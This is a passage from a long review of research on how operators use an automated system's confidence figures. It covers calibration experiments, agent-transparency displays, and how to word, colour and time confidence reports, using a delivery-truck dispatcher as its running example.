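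But showing the confidence figure did not significantly improve the accuracy of the final answers. Participants alone were right 65% of the time and the model 75%, and the model was more accurate at every level of confidence. People in that position would, on average, be right most often if they followed the model regardless of the figure.

Suppose a model gets 95% of easy cases and 55% of hard ones right, and the two kinds are equally common. A person who gets 50% of the hard cases right should always follow the model, which gives 75% overall, so the confidence figure doesn't help them. Someone who gets 70% of the hard cases right can use the figure to identify them, decide those cases themselves, and get 82.5% right overall.

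Zhang and colleagues tried to give some participants an advantage of this kind by showing them each person's marital status, the most important attribute, and telling them that the model lacked it. This made no significant difference to how often they chose the model's answer. But leaving out marital status had only reduced the model's accuracy from 84% to 83%, so knowing it gave participants little advantage. Each of the eight conditions also had only nine people, so the experiment could have missed a modest improvement.

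### When a track record outweighs the figure

Operators often know a machine's past performance as well as its current confidence. Rechkemmer and Yin (2022), in *When Confidence Meets Accuracy*, studied how people combine the two. Their 1,224 participants predicted whether someone at a speed-dating event would want to see a date again, with help from a statistical model. After 20 predictions, they learned how often the model had been right, then made 20 more.

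The researchers varied three things between participants: the model's stated accuracy on earlier data (60% or 90%), its accuracy in the first round (55% or 95%), and the confidence figures it showed (all between 50% and 80%, or all between 80% and 100%).

A higher confidence figure made participants believe the model's predictions were more likely to be right, by between 0.47 and 0.72 standard deviations. It did not reliably lead them to follow the model more often. The model's accuracy in the first round had a much larger effect on behaviour. In the second round, participants who had seen the model get 95% right were more likely to switch to its answer than those who had seen it get 55% right, by 0.75 standard deviations.

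That reaction was too strong. In the second round, every participant saw the same predictions, 80% of which were right. Participants' own first answers were right about 63% of the time, so those who rejected the model because of its poor start probably did worse as a result. A score of 55% on 20 cases is also weak evidence, with a standard 95% confidence interval of about 32% to 77%.

These results are compatible with those of Zhang and colleagues, whose participants saw confidence figures from across the whole range. Each of Rechkemmer and Yin's participants saw only high or only low figures, and so had less reason to treat one prediction differently from another. Rechkemmer and Yin also suggest that people regard accuracy as a fact and confidence as an estimate. They measured belief, trust and reliance, so their experiment doesn't show whether the confidence figures improved participants'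 final answers.

The gap between reported trust and behaviour also appears in research on AI advice. *Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk* (Fike, Wang and Bashir, 2026) reviews six studies of AI advice in risky or uncertain situations. Across these studies, a fall in reported trust did not consistently produce a matching fall in reliance. In an experiment by Klingbeil and colleagues, for example, people who saw an AI make errors reported less trust in it, but their reliance fell by less. The review is qualitative and does not pool effect sizes. None of the studies formally analysed calibration, so they can't show whether people's reliance matched the AI's performance.

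### Figures that are too high or too low

Most of these experiments used figures that were at least meant to be accurate. Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, deliberately distorted them. In their first experiment, 126 participants chose which of three cities a photograph showed, saw an AI's answer and confidence, and could then change their own answer. The AI was right 70% of the time for everyone, but its average confidence differed between groups:

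| AI's average confidence | How often participants adopted its advice | Average gain in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 60% (underconfident) | 40% | 6.5 points |
| 70% (calibrated) | 57% | 11.9 points |
| 80% (overconfident) | 70% | 7.2 points |

Overstating or understating the AI's confidence by 10 points removed roughly 40% of the benefit. Both groups given distorted figures differed from the calibrated group by about 0.6 to 0.7 standard deviations. Participants accepted more wrong advice from the overconfident AI and rejected more correct advice from the underconfident one. All three groups still improved on their first answers. No group saw the advice without a confidence figure, so the experiment doesn't show whether a distorted figure is worse than none.

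Only 29% of the people with the underconfident AI and 26% of those with the overconfident one recognised the problem. This is unsurprising, because miscalibration takes many cases to detect. If an AI reports 80% confidence and is right 70% of the time, an observer who checks every answer needs about 84 cases before the gap is twice the standard error. An operator who makes one delivery a night would need nearly three months, and conditions might change in that time.

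In a second experiment with another 126 people, Li and colleagues told participants whether the AI was overconfident or underconfident and gave them feedback on every practice answer. About three-quarters then recognised the error in its confidence. However, participants also trusted the AI's predictions less and rejected more of its correct advice instead of adjusting its figures (for example, reading 80% as about 70%), so their results did not significantly improve. Recalibrating the software before deployment is safer than asking operators to correct its figures in their heads.

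*Trustworthiness Perceptions of Machine Learning Algorithms* reports a similar result. Its 130 participants did better on an image-monitoring task with a calibrated model than with one that was highly confident whether it was right or wrong. The second model's confidence figures were too high and also did not separate good predictions from bad ones, so the comparison can't show which defect did more harm.

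### Effects on the operator's own confidence

A machine's confidence figure can also change how sure people are of themselves. In *As Confidence Aligns* (2025), an experiment with 270 participants, people's confidence in their own judgement moved towards the AI's confidence. The shift persisted after the AI was no longer involved, and it made most participants' self-confidence less well calibrated. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a study of explanations from language models, also found that participants were more confident in their decisions when the AI's certainty was high (partial eta squared 0.12).

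This could lead operators to take over when they shouldn't. Suppose a dispatcher succeeds 60% of the time by remote control, but comes to feel 80% sure of succeeding after a month with a truck that usually reports 90% confidence. If the truck reports 70% one night, the dispatcher would take over and reduce the chance of a delivery from 70% to 60%.

Higher self-confidence may also make people less willing to accept advice. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants gave a first answer and rated their confidence in it on a five-point scale before seeing the AI's answer. When the two answers differed, each extra point of confidence multiplied the odds of adopting the AI's answer by 0.58. Someone with a 50% chance of switching would have about a 37% chance if they were one point more confident. The analysis took into account whether each answer was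 right, but it was exploratory and covered only 206 decisions by 27 people.

The lasting shift in how sure operators feel also weakens the safeguard of asking for their opinion before showing them the machine's figure. If the machine's earlier figures have changed an operator's confidence, that opinion is only partly independent.

### When can a figure change the decision?

Even a calibrated confidence figure that varies from case to case helps only if the operator has a better option when it is low. The pilots could reverse their response, and the robot's supervisors could take the controls or abort. In the census task, participants could only replace the model's answer with their own, which was usually worse. A "don't know" option with a small penalty might have made the same figures useful, because participants could have skipped cases where both they and the model were likely to be wrong.

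The figure must also be the probability that the operator needs. Du, Huang and Yang (2019), in *Not all information is equal*, suggest that earlier studies disagreed partly because they disclosed different probabilities. Their example is an airport scanner that raises an alarm for 95% of threats and stays silent for 95% of harmless bags. If 1% of bags contain a threat, only 16% of alarms are real, because harmless bags far outnumber threats. An officer who reads "95%" as the chance that an alarm is real will greatly overestimate that chance.

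Du and colleagues tested this with 60 people, who had to keep simulated drones steady while looking for threats in photographs with help from an imperfect detector. Some participants saw the chance that an alarm, or the lack of one, was correct, and others saw the detector's overall chance of being right. Both groups relied on the detector more appropriately and scored higher than participants who saw rates like those in the airport example.

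How much the figure should change a decision depends on what the operator can see independently. Spain and Bliss (2009), in *The Effects of Automation Expertise and System Confidence on Trust Behaviors*, showed 41 students simulated radar images for one second each. An aid then reported a 75%, 50% or 25% chance that the image contained a target, and these figures matched the actual frequencies. For the clearer images, the study's averages imply the following results:

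| Aid's figure | False alarms (share of target-free images) | Correct answers by participants | Correct answers from always choosing the likelier option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 63% | about 70% | 75% |
| 50% | 40% | about 62% | 50% |
| 25% | 26% | about 70% | 75% |

Spain and Bliss describe the rise in false alarms as a drawback of showing confidence and compare it to automation bias, the habit of relying on a machine's output instead of thinking for oneself. But if a false alarm and a missed target are equally bad, participants didn't follow the aid enough. When the aid reported 75%, someone who always answered "target" would have raised a false alarm on every target-free image and still been right more often than the average participant. Participants' own eyesight was most useful when the aid reported 50%, which gave them no guidance. The extra false alarms would be a serious problem,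 however, if a false alarm could lead to an attack on civilians.

Operators also need enough attention to use the figure. In *Preventing Misuse and Disuse of Automated Systems*, Price (2012) asked people to choose prescription drug plans with a decision aid and found no difference in trust or performance between those who saw the aid's confidence and those who did not. Comparing many plans on many features is already demanding, and Price argues that more data cannot improve performance if people have no attention left to process it. Accurate figures are also expensive to produce, so Price recommends testing a confidence display against a version without one before building it into a product.

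A confidence figure can also come too late to help. McGuirl and Sarter's pilots saw changes in confidence while they could still respond, and the delivery truck's dispatchers decided before departure. A label that drops from "good" to "bad" when the robot is one square from a crater gives the operator almost no chance to act, even if it is accurate. Designers who want operators to take over at low confidence therefore need to measure how long taking over takes and give at least that much warning.

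## What should the machine disclose besides the figure?

The state of the bridge is only one of hundreds of facts that affect the truck's forecast. Nobody can read them all before every departure, so designers have to choose which ones to show. In several experiments, operators made better decisions when they could see the reasoning behind a machine's recommendation. One of these experiments, described below, varied both the reasoning and the confidence labels, and only the reasoning helped.

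### The contents of a full report

Besides the figure, a full confidence report contains:

- the event that the figure refers to. "90%" could be the chance that this truck completes tonight's run, or the share of all runs that trucks of this type complete.
- the competency standard, for instance that all the doughnuts arrive undamaged by 11 p.m.
- the information set and its age. The gang's position may come from a sensor reading four minutes ago, and the road map from a survey nine days ago.
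- known gaps, such as the lack of any data on road closures since that survey.
- the assumptions that matter most, and whether anyone or anything has checked them. If the screen lists only failed checks, an assumption that nobody has checked looks the same as one that has passed.
- the weakest factor. Three of the five confidence factors still have no formula, so an honest entry will often be "not scored".
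- what would change the estimate, such as a closure notice or a new sighting of the gang.

With the figure alone, the dispatcher can only decide whether to send the truck. These items help the dispatcher choose among other responses. Old sensor data is a reason to wait for a new reading, an unchecked bridge is a reason to make a phone call, and a weak plan is a reason to give the solver another ten minutes.

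### Choosing which assumptions to show

A long list of assumptions can be reduced to a few lines by asking how far the figure would move if each assumption were false, and whether the operator can find out if it is true.

The truck's software can answer the first question by changing one assumption at a time and simulating the trip again. Suppose the forecast is 90% when everything in the plan holds, and the simulations give these results:

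| Assumption | Forecast if false | Who can check it tonight | Where to show it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The river bridge is open | 10% | The dispatcher, by phone | Main screen |
| The processor will not overheat | 20% | The truck, with a temperature sensor | Main screen if the check fails |
| The gang has not learned the truck's habits | 40% | Nobody | Main screen, as a known gap |
| The cargo weighs 200 kg | 89% | The dispatcher, from the loading sheet | Detail page |

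It is safer to rank assumptions by how far the forecast would drop if each one proved false than by how much each lowers the forecast on average. If the software gives the bridge a 1% chance of being closed, that possibility lowers the forecast by only 0.8 percentage points, and ranking by the average would put the bridge at the bottom of the list. But a dispatcher with a radio may be able to estimate that chance better than the software. Ranking by the size of the drop alone would fill the screen with unlikely disasters, such as a landslide across every road. The second question removes most of these, because the dispatcher has no way to learn about them in advance.

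Which assumptions matter also depends on the stakes. If a failed run loses 10 points, any of the first three assumptions could change the decision. If it loses 1 point, the break-even chance is only 37.5%, so the dispatcher should send the truck even if the gang has learned its habits, and the line about the gang could move to the detail page.

Testing assumptions one at a time can miss the effect of several being false together. Suppose the truck can cross the river by either of two bridges. Closing one of them lowers the forecast from 90% to 85%, so neither bridge seems important. Closing both lowers it to 10%, and a single flood could close both. Designers therefore need to test assumptions together when one cause could make several of them false.

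These tests also take time. The aircraft study described earlier needed about 47 seconds to simulate one set of flights, so testing ten assumptions at that speed would take almost eight minutes. That may be acceptable before departure, but during a mission the software would have to use results stored in advance.

Operators can sometimes correct an assumption as well as check it. *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018) gives the example of a machine that explains that its plan takes three constraints into account. An operator who has intelligence reports unavailable to the machine may know that one constraint is irrelevant and tell the machine to ignore it. Without the explanation, the operator might never notice that the plan was worse than it needed to be.

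### The intelligence agencies' standard

Intelligence analysts also give forecasts to people who must act on them and rarely see the evidence. In October 2002, a US National Intelligence Estimate wrongly described Iraq's weapons programmes, and a research paper from the US National Intelligence University includes it among the estimates that used confidence language without explaining it. In 2004 Congress required reviews of how well the agencies express uncertainty, and a directive called ICD 203 put that requirement into practice in 2007. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence replaced the directive with a new version in 2015.

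ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015) distinguishes likelihood, the chance that an event will happen, from confidence, which is how much the analyst trusts the basis for that judgement, including the quantity and quality of the sources. It bars analysts from putting a confidence level and a degree of likelihood in the same sentence, because readers could confuse them. By these definitions, a truck's "80% confidence" is a likelihood, and a report that gives only the figure leaves out what ODNI calls confidence.

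An operator might need to know how much evidence supports a figure as well as the figure itself. For example, two trucks each report an 80% chance of delivery, one based on 800 successes in 1,000 similar runs and the other on 8 successes in 10. If each truck then fails twice, the first success rate falls to 79.8% and the second to 66.7%. When a truck has to leave immediately, the dispatcher has little choice but to treat the two figures alike. When there is time to gather more evidence, waiting is more worthwhile for the second truck, because its figure could still change a lot.

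ODNI's rules on assumptions are the closest existing model for a machine's report. Analysts should:

- keep assumptions distinct from the underlying information
- state an assumption explicitly when it is the "linchpin" of an argument or bridges a key gap in the information
- explain what follows for the judgement if the assumption is wrong
- identify, where appropriate, indicators that would alter the judgement.

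A machine should also say why it is uncertain, such as having old or limited information, and explain how a new judgement differs from earlier ones. For example, a truck that reported 90% confidence an hour ago and now reports 70% should give the reason for the change.

The linchpin rule corresponds to the question of how far the figure would move if an assumption were wrong. ODNI has no rule about whether the reader can verify the assumption, perhaps because readers of intelligence reports seldom can. A dispatcher can often verify one by telephone, so there is reason for a machine's report to go further than the directive.

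### Three levels of transparency

In research on robots and uncrewed vehicles, the best-known scheme is the Situation Awareness-based Agent Transparency model, or SAT. Chen, Procci and colleagues (2014), in *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency*, developed it for the US Army Research Laboratory. Situation awareness is a person's grasp of what is happening, what it means and what will probably happen next. The model applies this three-part division to the information that a machine displays about itself:

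- Level 1 covers the machine's current state, goals and proposed actions. For the truck, these include its position, destination and route.
- Level 2 covers its reasoning and the constraints on its plan. For example, the route crosses the river because the other road passes the gang's last known position.
- Level 3 covers predictions, the likelihood of success or failure, and the uncertainty in those predictions. The 90% figure belongs here, along with the expected arrival time and its margin of error.

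An operator doesn't always need all three. Chen and colleagues suggest that the proposed action and its predicted outcome may be enough in an urgent situation. They also don't expect more transparency to produce more trust. If the added information shows that a machine is unreliable, the operator should trust it less.

Uncertainty belongs to level 3, but several experiments add it as a separate, final layer to measure its effect. Missing information is harder to place. Chen and colleagues put it at level 2 in their design for a robot that accompanies soldiers. If the robot needs a continuous radio signal, for instance, an icon on its map can prompt the operator to confirm that the signal will be available. The operator is then checking an assumption, which ODNI's rules cover but the three levels do not list separately. A designer who uses only the model as a checklist could therefore show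 a margin of error and still leave out the assumption about the bridge.

### Experiments with teams of uncrewed vehicles

*Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management* (Mercado, Rupp and colleagues, 2016) tested the model on people who directed a mixed team of uncrewed vehicles. For each mission, a software agent recommended Plan A and offered Plan B as an alternative. Every participant used three displays, with eight missions on each. In three of the eight missions, Plan A was the wrong choice because of outside information, such as intelligence reports or the commander's intentions. Participants received this information in messages, along with other messages that were irrelevant.

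The simplest display showed only the plans. The second added the agent's reasoning about matters such as speed and sensor coverage, as text and as a wheel-shaped graphic. The third also marked what was uncertain, with statements such as "It is uncertain how fog will affect speed". Bhaskara (2017), in *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency*, a review for Australia's defence department, gives percentages that imply these results:

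| Display | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice rejected | All decisions correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plans only | 76% | 55% | 68% |
| Plans and reasoning | 87% | 67% | 80% |
| Plans, reasoning and uncertainty | 89% | 81% | 86% |

The last column combines the other two, weighted to reflect that five of every eight recommendations were right. People who saw only the plans did little better than the 62.5% they would have scored by always accepting Plan A.

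Showing the machine's reasoning significantly improved both acceptance of right advice and rejection of wrong advice. Adding its uncertainty helped participants reject wrong advice without making them reject more of the right advice. The statement about fog identified a particular input that might be wrong, which may be why it didn't make people more suspicious of the advice in general. The fuller displays did not increase decision time or workload.

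This experiment resembles the flooded bridge more closely than most, because the participants had information that the software lacked. But it was an easy test of transparency in one respect, since Bhaskara notes that the information supporting the explanations was always accurate, even when the recommendation was wrong. If a real truck had an outdated map, both its recommendation and its explanation would be based on that map.

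In *The IMPACT of Agent Transparency on Human Performance*, Stowers, Kasdaglis and colleagues (2020) used a similar task, in which an agent helped participants defend a base. Participants made better decisions with the more transparent displays and did not report a significantly higher workload, but they responded more slowly. Bhaskara describes an earlier report by the same group in which the fullest display showed the agent's assumption as well as the uncertainty behind it. One message said that the length of a search was uncertain and added, "The agent assumes that the man will be found quickly." The display always showed the two together, so we can't tell from the results whether stating the assumption made a difference.

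Uncertainty information did not help in every task. In an experiment by Selkowitz and colleagues, participants watched for threats while keeping track of a simulated supply robot. They understood the robot's reasoning and predicted its future state better when the display included its predictions as well as its reasons. Also showing how uncertain that information was did not improve their performance further. The experiment measured understanding rather than reliance, since participants answered questions about the robot but did not choose whether to accept its advice.

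### Reasoning and confidence tested together

*Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft, 2024) tested whether operators benefit from explanations, confidence labels or both. Each of 131 undergraduates completed 200 simulated missions. In each mission, they had up to 25 seconds to choose between two uncrewed vehicles, weighing travel time, fuel use and how easily others could detect the vehicle. Weather and other conditions along each route could change these values. A decision aid recommended one vehicle and was right 75% of the time.

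For half the missions, the display showed only how the aid ranked the importance of the three criteria. For the other half, it also showed which vehicle the aid rated better on each criterion, which conditions it had taken into account, and how much each condition changed the result. If the aid left rain on the route out of its calculation, the rain symbol still appeared on the map, so an attentive participant could find the mistake. Some correct recommendations also contained harmless errors, so finding an error was not enough reason to reject the advice.

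Sixty-seven of the participants also saw a label with each recommendation. They learned beforehand that "highly confident" meant 90% and "somewhat confident" meant 60%. The labels were accurate and equally common.

The explanations improved decisions. When participants could see the aid's calculations, they accepted more of the right advice (by 0.70 standard deviations without labels and 0.57 with them), were better at telling right advice from wrong (by 0.39 and 0.32 standard deviations), and reported a lower workload. Seeing labels did not improve results on any measure or make the explanations more useful.

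The labels made participants more cautious but no better at identifying mistakes. When the aid was only "somewhat confident", they rejected more of its wrong advice, but also more of its right advice, and took longer to decide.

Confidence information may still be useful. Even the "somewhat confident" advice was right 60% of the time, so a participant with no other evidence should have accepted it. A confidence display did help in McGuirl and Sarter's icing experiment, where Tatasciore and colleagues note that the aid was right in 89% of high-confidence cases and only 25% of low-confidence ones. A pilot could improve simply by rejecting low-confidence advice, although some of that advice was correct.

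The labels in the 2024 experiment could not have helped much even if participants had used them perfectly. Under the standard statistical model of such judgements, a participant can make about 82.5% of decisions correctly without labels and 84.7% with them. This assumes that the participant separates right from wrong advice moderately well (a sensitivity, or *d*′, of 1.5) and knows that the aid is right 75% of the time.

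The experiment was also better at detecting an effect of explanations than of labels. Every participant worked with both amounts of explanation, so the researchers could compare each person with themselves. For the labels, they had to compare two separate groups of about 65 people each, and a simple comparison of that size reaches significance only if the groups differ by at least about 0.35 standard deviations.

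### What additional information costs

Chen and colleagues warned in 2014 that more information on the screen should increase the operator's workload. The results since then vary:

| Experiment | Time to decide | Workload |
|---|---|---|
| Mercado and colleagues | no increase | no increase |
| Stowers and colleagues | longer | no significant increase |
| Tatasciore and colleagues | shorter | lower |

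The 2018 article on the SAT model describes another study, by Helldin and colleagues, in which people identified targets with the help of an automated classifier. They performed better when given information about the classifier's uncertainty and the accuracy of its sensors, but they took longer and had a higher workload.

These differences may arise because some displays reduce the operator's work while others add to it. Tatasciore and colleagues' graph showed participants how each condition changed the numbers, which they otherwise had to work out themselves. An operator told that the search time is uncertain must still work out how that affects the plan.

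An explanation can also make people accept wrong advice. Tatasciore and colleagues cite a 2021 experiment by Bhaskara and others in which participants with a more transparent display rejected less of the wrong advice. In their own experiment, participants tended to agree with the aid more when its calculations were visible. The extra agreement was with right advice, but participants did not reject wrong advice significantly more or less often, even though the display contained the evidence of each mistake. When an explanation takes effort to check, people may be persuaded by it without checking.

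Whether this is acceptable depends on how bad each kind of error is. Suppose that an aid is right 75% of the time, and that an explanation makes operators accept 8 percentage points more of its right advice and 5 points more of its wrong advice. In 100 decisions, they will accept 6 more right recommendations and 1.25 more wrong ones. The explanation does more harm than good if accepting a wrong recommendation is more than 4.8 times as bad as rejecting a right one.

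Adding one detail to a machine's explanation can cancel the explanation's benefit. In an experiment by Wright and colleagues, which Bhaskara describes, participants guided a convoy with help from a route-planning agent. One group saw only its recommendations to change route. A second group also saw the reason for each, such as dense fog in the area, and accepted significantly fewer wrong recommendations. A third group saw the reason and the age of the report behind it, such as one hour. They accepted significantly more wrong recommendations than the second group, and not significantly fewer than the first. In a second experiment, where participants had more information about their surroundings, showing the agent's reasoning had little effect on how readily they accepted its advice.

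The participants saw the age of the information with no indication of what it implied, so this result may not count against showing age in general. An hour-old report of fog may be useless, while an hour-old report of a collapsed bridge is probably still correct. Chen and colleagues summarise work in which Rovira and colleagues converted the age and quality of each source into a colour, from green for fully reliable to red for poor. When the task was demanding, performance suffered less among people who saw these colours than among people who had the same decision aid without them.

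In the house-price experiment described earlier, telling participants which facts the model lacked did not significantly improve their estimates. Together, these studies suggest that a machine should report any gap or old reading along with its effect on the figure, although none of them tested this directly.

Most of this evidence comes from simplified tasks, but *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* describes three studies of licensed crews in full nuclear power plant simulators. Tatasciore and colleagues include it among studies of experts that generally support transparency. They also warn, based on it, that transparency across a whole system can change people's roles and affect performance in unexpected ways.

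### A specimen report for the truck and the bridge

The following report is a made-up example that no study has tested. As before, the dispatcher has heard about the flood and gives the bridge a 60% chance of being open. A failed run loses 10 points, a delivery earns 1, and keeping the truck at home loses 0.25.

The bare version of the report reads:

> Confidence: 90%

The version with its basis reads:

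| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Forecast | 90% chance of delivery on tonight's route |
| Standard | All cargo undamaged, by 11 p.m. |
| Information | Gang's position: 4 minutes old. Road map: 9 days old |
| Known gap | No data on road closures since the map survey |
| Main assumption | River bridge is open. **Not checked.** If closed: 10% |
| Weakest factor | Accuracy of the road map: not scored |
| Would change the forecast | A closure notice, or a sighting of the gang near the route |

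Given only the figure, the dispatcher has no reason to connect the flood with the truck. At 90%, sending the truck is worth −0.1 points on average, which is better than −0.25, so the dispatcher sends it. Given the fuller report, the dispatcher can combine the radio news with the two forecasts and get 58%, as calculated earlier. Sending the truck is then worth −3.62 points, so it should stay at home.

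From the report, the dispatcher can also see a better option, phoning the road authority. If the call costs nothing and the answer is reliable, the dispatcher can send the truck only when the bridge is open. This is worth −0.16 points on average, slightly better than cancelling without a call.

If a failed run lost only 1 point, the dispatcher should send the truck whether the estimate is 90% or 58%. The fuller report would still be more accurate, but it would not change the decision.

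The line about the bridge can also do harm on nights without a flood. Suppose five nights in 200 have such a flood warning, and the bridge never closes on the other 195. Keeping the truck at home on those five nights saves about 17 points in total, while cancelling a run on an ordinary night loses 0.15 points compared with sending the truck. If the dispatcher responded to the words "not checked" by cancelling more than about 112 of the 195 ordinary runs, the fuller report would do more harm than good. The report could add that the bridge is closed on only about one night in 100, which would give a dispatcher who has heard nothing about a flood a reason to send the truck.

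## How should a confidence report be worded, drawn and timed?

The truck's forecast could appear on the dispatcher's screen as "90%", "nine runs in ten", "very likely" or a green light. It could appear once before departure, stay visible throughout the trip, or appear only when something changes. Much of the evidence comes from studies of intelligence reports, medical images and chatbots, because few experiments with robots have compared these choices.

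### Words

People attach very different numbers to the same probability word. *Imprecision and Preferences in Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities in Health* reviews 24 studies in which participants translated these words into numbers. "Very likely" averaged 84% and "rare" averaged 10%, but individual answers varied widely. The order of the words is more stable. In *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans* (2024), 94 people put numbers on 14 phrases, and their average answers rose steadily from the least to the most confident phrase. A dispatcher can therefore learn from labels that tonight looks better than last night, but not whether the chance of delivery is above 89%.

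Part of the disagreement comes from context. Wintle, Fraser and colleagues note in *Verbal probabilities* (2019) that people read a phrase differently when the event is more serious or easier to remember. Even weather forecasters, who learn to attach particular numbers to phrases, attach different ones when the context changes. People also respond to whether a phrase stresses that something may happen or that it may not. In one study they cite, almost three times as many people endorsed a medical treatment with "some possibility" of working as one whose effectiveness was "quite uncertain", although a control group gave the two phrases the same probability.

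Wintle and colleagues tested a remedy on 924 people, who read eight sentences from US intelligence reports. Each contained one of four phrases that the intelligence agencies officially define as a range of probabilities. "Likely", for example, means 55–80%. Participants gave their lowest, highest and best estimates of the probability the writers meant.

| What participants saw | Average overlap with the official range | Best estimate inside the official range |
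|---|---|---|
| The phrase alone | 32% | 59% |
| The phrase and a link to a table of ranges | 39% | 64% |
| The phrase, with its range in a pop-up | 40% | 65% |
| The phrase, with its range in brackets | 66% | 82% |

The overlap scores understate how well people did. Someone who reads "likely" as 65–75% is entirely within the official range but scores only 40%, because the official range is wider. The brackets also did better on participants' best estimates, which are a fairer measure. The link and the pop-up helped little because fewer than half the participants used them, even though the instructions mentioned the pop-up.

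The order of the word and the number also matters. *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments*, from the European Food Safety Authority, describes an experiment by Jenkins and colleagues in which people tended to illustrate "unlikely [20% chance]" with outcomes at or beyond the extreme end of the possible range. They did not do this when the number came first, as in "20% chance [unlikely]". The truck's display should therefore probably put the number first, as in "10% (very unlikely)".

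Vague hedging is a poor way to report confidence. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) summarises earlier work in which hedged wording made people accept fewer of an AI's answers without making their decisions more accurate.

### Percentages, frequencies and ranges

*Dimensions of uncertainty communication* points out that numbers have an advantage over words because people can use them in further calculations. For example, the dispatcher could not have worked out the effect of the flood warning from "very likely" and "very unlikely".

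But people can misunderstand what a percentage refers to. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, interviewed eight chatbot users about confidence figures. Some took the percentage as the chance that the answer was correct, and others as the share of the answer that was correct or that came from the cited source. One thought that high confidence meant the chatbot had already checked its work. Similarly, a dispatcher could read "90%" to mean that nine-tenths of the doughnuts will arrive. Naming the event beside the figure, as a full report does, should prevent this misreading.

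Warren and colleagues also compared labels, percentages and several other indicators in an experiment with 5,151 people. The indicators had small effects on how accurate and trustworthy the chatbot seemed, and those effects disappeared once participants learned whether the answer was right.

A natural frequency expresses a probability as a count, such as "9 runs in 10". Cao, Liu and Huang (2024), in *Designing for Appropriate Reliance*, tested this format with 50 people who judged whether photographs showed skin cancer. Participants gave an answer, saw an AI's answer and could then change their own. One group saw no confidence information, one saw uncalibrated percentages, one saw calibrated percentages, and one saw calibrated frequencies. Only the frequency group switched to the AI's answer more often when the AI's confidence was higher.

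This result supports frequencies less strongly than it appears to, because the wording changed the numbers as well as the format. When the AI's calibrated confidence was 72%, participants in the fourth group read that the AI would call 72 of 100 similar samples benign, and that 51 of those 72 would be benign. But an AI that is 72% confident that a mole is benign would call all 100 such moles benign, and about 72 of them would be. The 51 comes from multiplying the confidence by itself, which exaggerates the differences between cases, so that confidence levels of 60% and 96% become 36 and 92 in 100. Participants may have responded to that larger gap and not to the format.

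The frequencies didn't protect people from bad advice either. When the AI was wrong and participants had first disagreed with it, they switched to the wrong answer in 12 of 21 cases with frequencies and 8 of 18 with no confidence information, not a significant difference. The census experiment described earlier also used frequencies, and its participants followed confident advice more often without getting more answers right.

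A range can show how much evidence supports a figure. The two trucks in the previous section both report 80%, one after 800 successes in 1,000 runs and the other after 8 in 10. Their standard 95% confidence intervals are about 77% to 82% and about 44% to 97%, respectively. However, *Trust Calibration for Joint Human/AI Decision-making in Dynamic and Uncertain Contexts* warns that both experts and non-experts misread graphics that show uncertainty. Plain counts, such as "8 successes in 10 runs", may be easier to understand. Wintle and colleagues tested ranges only as translations of words, so their results don't settle the matter.

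### Colours and graphs

*Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Based Decision Support Systems* (Markus, Borowski and Isenhardt, 2026) compared numbers with traffic lights as ways to show an AI's confidence. The 104 participants answered ten customer emails about Wi-Fi adapters by choosing from eight prepared replies ranked by an AI. One group saw a decimal number beside each reply and the other saw a coloured light. The totals imply that participants chose the right reply 92% of the time with numbers and 91% with lights. Workload did not differ significantly between the groups.

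In two emails the AI ranked the right reply second, and the results went in opposite directions:

| AI's scores for its first and second choices | Colours | Correct with numbers | Correct with lights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 and 0.24 | yellow and red | 51 of 53 | 43 of 51 |
| 0.57 and 0.43 | yellow and yellow | 35 of 53 | 45 of 51 |

In the first email, the right reply had a red light, which may have discouraged people from choosing it. In the second, both replies had the same colour, so participants had to read them and choose for themselves. The researchers did not randomise which emails had uncertain recommendations, so the difficulty of the emails may also have contributed.

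Colours hide differences within a band and exaggerate differences across a cut-off, as do Conlon and colleagues' five labels. Designers should therefore base the cut-offs on the decision. If the light turned green at 80%, the dispatcher would see green at 85%, even though the 10-point penalty for failure makes the break-even chance 89%.

Marusich and colleagues suggest that graphs may be more useful when an operator has to compare many figures at once, but note that few experiments have compared graphs directly with numbers. They also doubt that one best graphic exists, because the right choice may depend on the task, the moment and the person.

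### One score or several

Separate scores can direct attention to the weak part of a machine's work. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) tested this with 192 people who answered eight hard medical questions with help from a language model. The model was right about half of them. Participants saw no uncertainty information, one score for the whole answer, a score for each step of the reasoning, or a colour for each word. They could also follow links and search the web.

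None of the displays significantly improved accuracy, which ranged from 62% with one overall score to 66% with no score. With word-by-word colours, participants agreed with the model more often (73%, compared with 67% without scores). With step-by-step scores, they opened fewer links and ran fewer web searches. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that these participants felt able to judge the answer from the display. That is worrying if the scores are unreliable, and the researchers deliberately kept the overconfident scores that language models often produce.

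Reasoning steps are not the same as the five factors of a truck's confidence, so this evidence is indirect.

A machine could report only its lowest-scoring factor instead of showing every one, as Israelsen and colleagues suggest. An average can hide a serious weakness. If four factors score 0.9 on a common scale and the fifth scores 0.2, the average is still fairly high, at 0.76. A display that reads "Weakest factor: solver quality, 0.2" shows the operator the low score directly.

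The lowest score can also alarm the dispatcher unnecessarily when a delivery is easy, and a factor that has not yet been scored may be even weaker. Israelsen and colleagues did not test the idea on operators. Showing both the forecast and the weakest factor would at least keep the dispatcher from mistaking one for the other.

### Before the task or throughout it

Before a task, operators want to know how a robot might fail as well as how often. In *How Users Understand Robot Foundation Model Performance through Task Success Rates*, Sheidlower, Huang and colleagues (2026) showed people 16 household jobs, such as moving a bottle of tea to a refrigerator door. Participants saw different combinations of the robot's estimated success rate, its most likely failure, and the same two facts about a similar job. Among the 101 people whose responses were analysed, each item increased the sense of having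 enough information, and success rates increased it more than failure descriptions did.

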